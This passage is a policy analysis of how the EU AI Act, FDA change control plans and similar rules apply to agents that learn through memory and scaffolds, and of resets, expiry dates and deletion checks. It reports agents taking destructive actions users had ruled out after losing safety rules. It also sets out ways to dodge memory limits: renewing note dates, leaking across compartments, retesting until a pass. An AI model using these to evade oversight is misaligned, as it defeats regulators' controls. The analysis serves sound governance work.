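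The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the documentation to describe the planned changes in detail and explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements. For the hiring tool, "the system will learn from managers' feedback" would be a poor description because it would allow the note about gaps in work history. A better description might allow only notes on job titles and qualifications, and require a bias test before each new note takes effect.

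CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition leaves more room for later changes, and for most listed uses no outside body checks it before release. The provider must still show that the system will comply across the full range of changes it describes, so a very broad definition should require more evidence.

Small changes can also add up. A hundred notes might each have a negligible effect but together change whom the tool recommends. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would raise companies' costs.

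The postponement also raises the question of whether accumulating memory counts as a design change. A high-risk system of a type already on the market before the new rules apply is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Rewriting the scaffold could well count as such a change. A company whose product only accumulates notes would probably argue that the design hasn't changed, since the company designed it to store notes.

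### The Commission's compute test

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most agents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. They cover the model's provider, but another company that modifies the model can become a provider too.

According to Freshfields, a law firm, a company that modifies an AI model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the European Commission uses training compute as a substitute. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that crosses it has a provider's duties only for the modification. The guidelines behind this test aren't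 legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Freshfields explains that a company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it should use one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

An agent will never reach this threshold by writing notes, because writing a note involves no training. Training runs large amounts of text through the model, measures the errors and works backwards to adjust the weights. To write a note, the agent only has to run the model forwards, which takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. If a model with 100 billion weights reads 5,000 tokens and writes a 200-token note, it performs about 10¹⁵ operations. Even if these counted as training, the agent would have to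 write about three billion such notes to cross the threshold.

Scaffold changes don't count either, because they alter program files and not the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own software without adding to its model's training compute. The test would also miss cartridges and most other small trained add-ons, because training them takes far too little compute to reach the threshold.

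This makes sense for a rule meant to spare small companies the paperwork required of model developers. If the same rule were used to limit self-improvement, it would miss nearly all learning outside the weights, whatever threshold the Commission set.

The test also doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by that developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer could train the model on its agents' notes every night without triggering the test. It would still have to update its documentation and, if the model had systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk.

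### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The United States has a more detailed procedure for medical devices that change. A 2019 discussion paper from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. A locked algorithm doesn't change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

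By this definition, an agent with frozen weights and a growing memory store is not locked, because a new note can change its response to the same input. "Locked" describes how the whole device behaves, while "frozen" describes only its weights. (Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they may not be strictly locked even without memory.)

The FDA's paper also separated learning from updating. A device can collect experience and work out an improvement, but its behaviour changes only when the new version takes effect. A maker can put a test or a human decision between the two. The memory-tidying job in Anthropic's hosted agents already allows such a check.

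In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. A maker submits the plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance is not binding, but it recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
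- a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

The FDA expects the changes to be specific, limited in number and testable, and to keep the device within its intended use. The plan should also explain whether software or people will implement each change, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's device will adapt separately. That last distinction corresponds to the one between pooled learning and memory that stays with one user.

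The guidance mainly covers retraining models and gives no detailed method for evaluating a memory store. In November 2024, the FDA asked an advisory committee how to assess devices that use generative AI. Such devices are hard to assess because they can receive and produce almost any text, and because their makers may rely on another company's language model, which that company can change. A plan for a memory store would have to specify the exact model as well as the permitted notes, because a new model could respond differently to the same notes.

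### A change control plan for a memory store

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that reads adults' chest X-rays and drafts reports for radiologists. Its weights are fixed, but after a radiologist corrects a draft, it can save a note such as "Images from the portable scanner on ward 6 are often rotated, which can make the heart look enlarged." A short plan, with invented numbers, could look like this.

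| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The assistant may keep up to 300 written notes on scanners, image quality and report wording. Each hospital has its own store. |
| Changes that need a new application | Stored code, changes to the scaffold or the model, use on children, and reports on conditions outside the original approval. |
| Data | Each note carries a record of the correction behind it and the radiologist who made it. The assistant never has access to the test images. |
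| Writing notes | The assistant proposes notes during the week. They have no effect on its reports until the whole revised store passes the tests. |
| Testing | The revised store must help the assistant find at least 93% of 400 collapsed lungs, with false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy images. Results for each age group and sex must stay within 2 percentage points of those at release. |
| Release | A named radiologist approves the new store, and staff receive a list of changes. The hospital restores the old store if errors rise in use. |
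| Benefits and risks | The assistant should repeat fewer mistakes. It might apply a lesson from one scanner to another, or combine harmless notes in a harmful way, so the hospital tests all the notes together. |

The plan replaces the FDA's section on retraining with rules for writing notes, but the other parts need little change. The hospital compares each new store with the original release, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed.

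The test can pass a store that falls below the required standard. Suppose a revised store lowers the assistant's true detection rate to 92%, below the required 93%. On 400 test cases, the assistant would still score at least 93% by chance about a quarter of the time. If it could keep rewording its notes and retaking the test, it would probably pass eventually without getting better. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and have the hospital replace the test images regularly.

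A plan like this would give supporters of a self-modification ban much of what they want. People approve the kinds of change in advance, approve the new store before it takes effect, and can reverse it. But the plan works because the assistant does one job with a measurable result.

### Similar rules elsewhere

In 2023, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the FDA and their Canadian counterpart jointly published principles for change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the device.

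As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law treated learning much as the EU does. A change from a high-risk system's continued learning did not count as a substantial modification if it had been determined in advance in the initial impact assessment and included in the technical documentation. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, but its wording shows that the EU's approach can also fit a law focused on discrimination.

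In the EU, a learning medical device may have to satisfy both the AI Act and the medical device rules. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says it is unclear how the two fit together for such devices. A maker with a valid change plan under the AI Act could therefore still be unsure whether the product needs a new assessment as a medical device.

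The EU's new machinery rules, which apply from January 2027, list safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to CERRE. Because the phrase refers to behaviour, it could plausibly include a robot's safety system whose model is frozen but whose responses change as its memory grows.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification similarly to the AI Act. CERRE explains that under draft guidance, it matters whether a software update creates new ways to attack the product or makes known attacks more likely. A stored script with access to a firm's passwords could do either, even if it made the agent better at its job. A safety review of memory would therefore have to examine what a skill can access as well as what it does.

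### Testing for change beyond what was assessed

The rules for AI systems and medical devices share a basic idea, which a simple formula can express. Let θ be an agent's weights, M its memory and H its scaffold. The assessment measures results S₁ to Sₙ, such as accuracy and bias, and sets an acceptable range for each. A later version stays within the assessment if

lᵢ ≤ Sᵢ(θ′, M′, H′) ≤ uᵢ for every i

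and people still use it for the purposes assessed. Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest acceptable values of result i, and the marks on θ′, M′ and H′ show that any of the three parts may have changed.

This is stricter than the AI Act in one way, because under the Act a change must also be unplanned to count as a substantial modification. But it shows why none of these rules gives memory a general exemption. The X-ray assistant's maker could retrain the model under an authorised plan and stay within the assessment, but a note telling the assistant to report on children's X-rays would take it outside the assessment, because the maker assessed it only for adults.

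Premise 1 in the case for an exemption, that the model is unchanged, therefore carries little weight under these laws. Premise 6, that the behaviour of the whole agent matters, is much closer to how they work. However, the laws allow a great deal of learning if the provider has described it, tested it and set limits on it.

### Why general agents are harder to assess

A general agent may have no assessed version to compare later versions with. CERRE makes this point about general-purpose AI systems, which normally reach the market without a conformity assessment for a particular purpose. The maker of the X-ray assistant can compare the assistant's current results with those at release, but the maker of an agent that sends invoices, writes code and books travel would first have to choose which of thousands of tasks to test.

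Useful learning is also hard to describe in advance. The invoice agent needed memory because nobody had told it about the "Release" button. A plan that listed every permitted lesson would prevent it from learning anything unexpected, while one that allowed "notes about any website" would barely limit it. A plan could instead restrict the form and effects of learning, for example by allowing text but not code, forbidding notes that expand the agent's permissions, and keeping each firm's store separate.

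Another problem is that product rules mostly guard against a product becoming worse. The X-ray plan requires the assistant to find at least 93% of collapsed lungs but sets no maximum, and if the notes raised its detection rate to 99%, the improvement would be welcome. A self-modification ban is meant to stop some abilities from growing too far, so it would need upper limits, and the values of uᵢ in the formula would matter most.

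Drafters could set upper limits for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, instead of assessing everything an agent does. ControlAI's draft bill already lists four such abilities. An agent could then learn freely about invoices, but an increase in its hacking ability beyond the limit would need approval, whether it came from new weights, notes or code. This would cover the main danger, but it would still depend on testers finding the agent's best performance with its current memory, which may contain a customer's private work.

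An agent's purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. CERRE gives the example of a company that buys a general assistant for all its staff. Human resources staff might ask it to summarise a CV, then to compare two candidates. If the assistant had a memory store, it could save the comparison as a skill and offer to rank every applicant the following month. The company might then have a high-risk hiring system that nobody had assessed.

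Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines would cover linked and agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help classify such systems, but someone would still have to notice what the agent had started doing.

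Linked systems can also become unsafe in combination even when each stays within its own plan. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first system's maker releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system, which its maker tested with the old scores, may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

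Agents that share a memory store are linked in the same way. One agent's approved note becomes another agent's input, perhaps for a task the reviewer never considered. Assessing either agent alone would not reveal this, so the operator would have to test them together whenever the shared store changed in a way that could affect their work.

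## Resets, expiry dates and separate memory compartments

It may be impossible to test everything a general agent learns, but a law could limit how long the agent keeps its lessons and who else receives them. Supporters of an exemption assume that memory is reversible and local (premises 4 and 5), and such limits would turn those assumptions into requirements. There are five main kinds:

- A reset clears the memory at a set point, such as the end of a task or every Sunday night.
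- An expiry date removes each entry when it reaches a certain age.
- Compartments keep separate stores for different tasks, users or agents, and stop entries from moving between them.
- A cap limits the size of a store.
- A rollback returns the store to an earlier version that someone has approved.

Expiry dates need a rule for rewritten entries. Suppose the invoice agent must delete its notes after seven days, and on the sixth day it copies its note about the "Release" button into a new one. If the new note gets a new date, the agent can keep the lesson indefinitely by repeating this. An entry should therefore carry the date of the oldest material the agent used to write it.

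### How much experience each limit allows

Suppose 1,000 agents each do 20 tasks a day and save a record of every task, called an episode. If episodes expire after seven days, a store shared by all the agents holds at most 1,000 × 20 × 7 = 140,000 episodes. If each agent has its own compartment instead, each compartment holds at most 20 × 7 = 140 episodes.

| Limit | Most episodes in one agent's own store | Most episodes in a shared store |
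|---|---|---|
| None, after one year | 7,300 | 7,300,000 |
| Seven-day expiry | 140 | 140,000 |
| Reset every night | 20 | 20,000 |
| Cap of 100 episodes per store | 100 | 100 |

The difference matters most for rare events, such as the portal fault that affects one invoice in 10,000. A store of 140 episodes has about a 1.4% chance of containing an example, while the shared store would contain about 14.

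A rollback doesn't cap how much an agent can learn, and it can help the agent learn more. When Liu and colleagues' SkillVine system returns to an earlier skill library, it favours versions that solve tasks the current one fails. A rollback therefore restricts learning only if the agent can't use the discarded versions again.

### Why the number of entries says little about ability

A store with few entries can still make an agent much more capable. Hu and colleagues' SELM system keeps at most 30 active skills and gives the model only three per task, yet it raised Opus 4.6's spreadsheet score by 62 points.

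The researchers also tracked a skill library for the small model Qwen3-30B. With the initial five skills, the model scored 17.5% on the spreadsheet tasks used to choose between versions. Doubling the library to ten skills left the score unchanged. The next round left 11 skills and raised the score to 30.0%. After further edits and removals, the final library also had 11 skills. On a separate test, the model scored 36.4% with the final library and 30.0% with no skills.

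A regulator who counted memory entries would have seen the most growth in the round that brought no improvement. A cap or an expiry date limits the records an agent can learn from, but a single script distilled from 140,000 episodes could contain most of what was useful in them. Limits on memory therefore can't replace tests of what the agent can do.

### Earlier proposals to separate learning from work

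The idea of separating an AI system's work from its learning predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines an expert who can't form new long-term memories because of a drug. The expert could still solve hard problems, so competence doesn't require continued learning. Drexler notes that AI developers already separate work from learning, since each released version of a system can stay fixed. He adds that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, which is the principle behind separate memory compartments.

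A memory store lets an agent learn while it works, and a reset after each task would separate learning from work again. But Drexler didn't expect this separation to slow progress. In his model, a central service collects data from many copies of a system, builds a better version, tests it and releases it. A law that required resets but let the developer keep the agents' logs would still allow this process. Changes learned from experience would be tested before release, which is valuable, but the law wouldn't limit how much the system improves.

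Some proposals for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, would erase the system's memory after every answer. The main purpose was to stop the system from pursuing a plan across many conversations, not to stop it from getting better at its work. The person asking still remembers the answers and can include one in the next question.

### How lessons survive deletion

Deleting a record often leaves its content in notes that the agent wrote from it. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a model summarize the conversations and record facts from them. They then deleted the original messages and searched everything that was left. Ordinary deletion left traces of 70 secrets, and 60 were still readable word for word in the model's notes.

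Information can also survive in pieces. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) stored the parts of a secret code in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. No record contained the whole code, but three models rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 secrets, each with a trail of related evidence, and had a model choose ten further messages to delete. The secret could still be recovered from the remaining evidence in 39% to 76% of cases.

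To fix this, Ameur and colleagues encrypt each entry with a key computed from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that entry. Destroying the key to one message makes every entry based on it unreadable, including copies in backups. With this method, none of the 71 secrets remained readable.

However, it also destroys notes that merely had the message in view. If a note draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the note is

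1 − (1 − p)^f

When p is 1%, this is about 4% for a note based on four messages and 63% for one based on 100. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the notes when the agent summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time.

Expiry dates make this harder, because they eventually remove every source. If the invoice agent updates a customer profile each week from the previous week's profile, the profile derives from every earlier week. Under a strict seven-day rule, the agent would have to delete the profile and start again. To enforce such a rule, an inspector would need a record of what was in the model's context when it wrote each entry.

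**Backups and leftover data.** A database can keep deleted rows in unused space until new data overwrites them. In a smaller test by Ameur and colleagues, all 35 deleted secrets were still in the raw files. They also found that the delete command in mem0, an open-source memory tool, copies the deleted memory's text into a history table. Other systems never delete entries. *Always-On Agents* notes that the usual way to make an agent "forget" is to rank old entries lower, so the right search can still find them. An inspector would have to search the raw files and backups, or confirm that the operator had destroyed their encryption keys.

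**Files and code in the workplace.** The invoice agent might leave its script in a shared folder, or name a file "reload before release". *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) showed that such traces can serve as memory without anyone intending it. In its experiments, simple learning programs searched a grid for a hidden goal. A program that could see the shortest path marked on the ground collected more reward than one with four times as many parameters and no visible path. These programs were far simpler than language models, but an inspector could make the same comparison by running a freshly reset agent in its real workplace and in a clean copy of that workplace.

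After a reset, an agent can recover lost information by asking another agent that hasn't been reset. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that information leaks most easily when every agent's memory connects to every other's, and proposes filtering each search by the agent's access rights. That filter wouldn't stop one agent from sending the information to another in a message. An inspector could check for such leaks by planting a false fact in one compartment, as with training data, and asking agents in other compartments about it.

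A clerk might keep the note about the "Release" button in a document and paste it back after every reset. There is little reason for a ban on self-improvement to prevent this, because a person has decided what the agent should know. A program that restores the agent's whole memory every Monday is different, because no person chooses what to restore. To distinguish the two cases, the logs would have to record who or what wrote each entry.

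Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a coded fingerprint of deleted text and blocks the same text from being stored again. It blocks only exact copies, so changing one capital letter lets the text through.

If the developer trains the model on stored episodes before they expire, the model retains what it learned from them in its weights, where limits on the memory store don't apply. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare the training records with the expiry dates.

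### What resets cost

At 20 invoices a day, the invoice agent would have to rediscover the "Release" button once every 140 invoices if its memory were reset weekly, and for every invoice if it were reset after each task.

Several experiments give a rough idea of how much performance a reset would lose. In ContinualSkillBench, agents that kept what they learned scored about 17% higher than agents whose memory was wiped before each task. Hu and colleagues report that a skill library raised Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from 57.6% to 73.1% on questions about US Treasury documents, and from 38.5% to 57.8% on research-level mathematics. Wiping the library would lose those gains until the agent relearned the skills.

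Partial deletion can also make an agent's answers worse. When Ameur and colleagues deleted 1% of messages and every note based on them, the quality of the agent's answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 on a 100-point scale, counting only questions whose evidence had survived. Having the model rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages brought the score back to 27.9 but required extra computing.

Resets restrict slow learning much more than quick learning. An agent that can find the "Release" button in ten minutes loses little from a weekly reset. Voyager needed 102 rounds to reach diamond tools in its one successful run. A reset every 50 rounds would probably have prevented that, but would hardly have affected its progress to wooden and stone tools. Resets therefore address the worry that skills build on one another (premise 7) better than the worry about a single dangerous lesson.

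Clearing memory can also remove instructions that keep an agent safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes incidents in which software shortened an agent's context and dropped rules such as "confirm before acting". The agents then took destructive actions that users had explicitly ruled out. An operator should keep such rules in a protected file that the scaffold loads after every reset.

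### Comparing an agent with and without its memory

Saleh and colleagues offer a good way to check whether a deletion worked. For each secret, they prepared two copies of an agent with the same weights and background records. They gave one copy the secret and, after it wrote a summary, deleted the original record. The other copy never received the secret. Any difference in what the copies could recall must have come from the deleted record.

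With a small Qwen model, one direct question recovered the secret from 68% of the exposed copies and none of the others. The summaries were just the records joined together verbatim, so a real summary might leak less. When the researchers also removed every summary based on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records, recovery fell to zero.

The researchers had no third copy that kept its memory, so they can't say what share of the knowledge the deletion removed. An inspector of the invoice agent could add such a copy and give all three the same invoices on a test version of the portal. The scores below are invented.

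| Copy of the agent | Invoices sent correctly |
|---|---|
| Keeps its memory | 86% |
| Has just had a reset | 30% |
| Has never used the portal | 5% |

Here the memory adds 81 points, and 25 of them remain after the reset. The inspector could find where those 25 points come from by removing one possible source at a time. If the reset copy drops to 5% in a clean workplace, the lesson was stored in the files around it.

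The test needs enough tasks to be reliable. With 50 invoices per copy, a 25-point leak would show clearly, but a 5-point leak could easily go unnoticed.

Inspectors should also read the agent's replies. Saleh and colleagues found that two models scored zero under one scoring program even though about three-quarters of their replies contained the secret. The instructions specified one answer format, but the program checked for another.

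Testing an agent for a skill is harder than testing it for a secret, because one question can reveal whether it remembers a door code but not whether it has become better at breaking into computers. The inspector would need to give the agent tasks that use the skill and compare its results with those of a copy from before it learned.

### Logs and agents on a user's own machine

Most of these checks depend on logs, and an operator that controls its own logs could delete an entry from both the memory and the log. To make such deletions detectable, the operator could send a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. The regulator wouldn't see the contents, but a log that was changed later would no longer match its fingerprint. This wouldn't catch an operator that left something out of the log on the day itself.

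The logs should cover the writing, keeping and retrieval of memories as well as their deletion. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over each of these steps, because an agent may later treat something it saved in passing as established knowledge.

Limits on memory are much easier to enforce for an agent that runs on a company's servers than for one on a user's own machine. The user can copy the memory folder before a reset and put it back afterwards, or change the computer's clock so that nothing expires. The encryption designed by Ameur and colleagues doesn't prevent this, since it can't affect copies made before the deletion.

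If the agent on the user's machine calls a model on a company's servers, the company receives the whole context with each request. It could look for notes that should have expired, though users might object to a company searching their work. If the user has downloaded the model as well, nobody else sees the context. A law could still require companies to sell agents with expiry turned on by default. That would affect people who never change the settings, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted an agent to keep learning.

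### When the law requires a company to keep the data

A rule that makes agents forget can conflict with rules that make companies keep evidence. Automatically deleting an agent's memory when it expires would violate a preservation order under ControlAI's draft bill, and so would ordinary edits to the memory. The EU's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, far longer than a seven-day memory would last.

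The conflict is smaller if the law distinguishes between what the agent can read and what anyone can read. Blocking an agent's access to old entries is enough to stop it from learning. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes an unchangeable log beside the memory that the agent edits. This log can preserve evidence without being used for learning if neither the agent nor the developer's training software can access it, and if the operator cannot restore entries from it without approval.

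This doesn't satisfy a user who wants personal information erased, because the information still exists. Permanent erasure can also be abused. If an agent broke into another company's network, its operator could destroy the key to one record while claiming to honour a deletion request, and then neither the agent nor investigators could read any note derived from that record. The law would therefore need to suspend permanent erasure once an investigation begins and require someone other than the operator to hold a copy of the keys. The agent could still lose access to the entries on the usual date.
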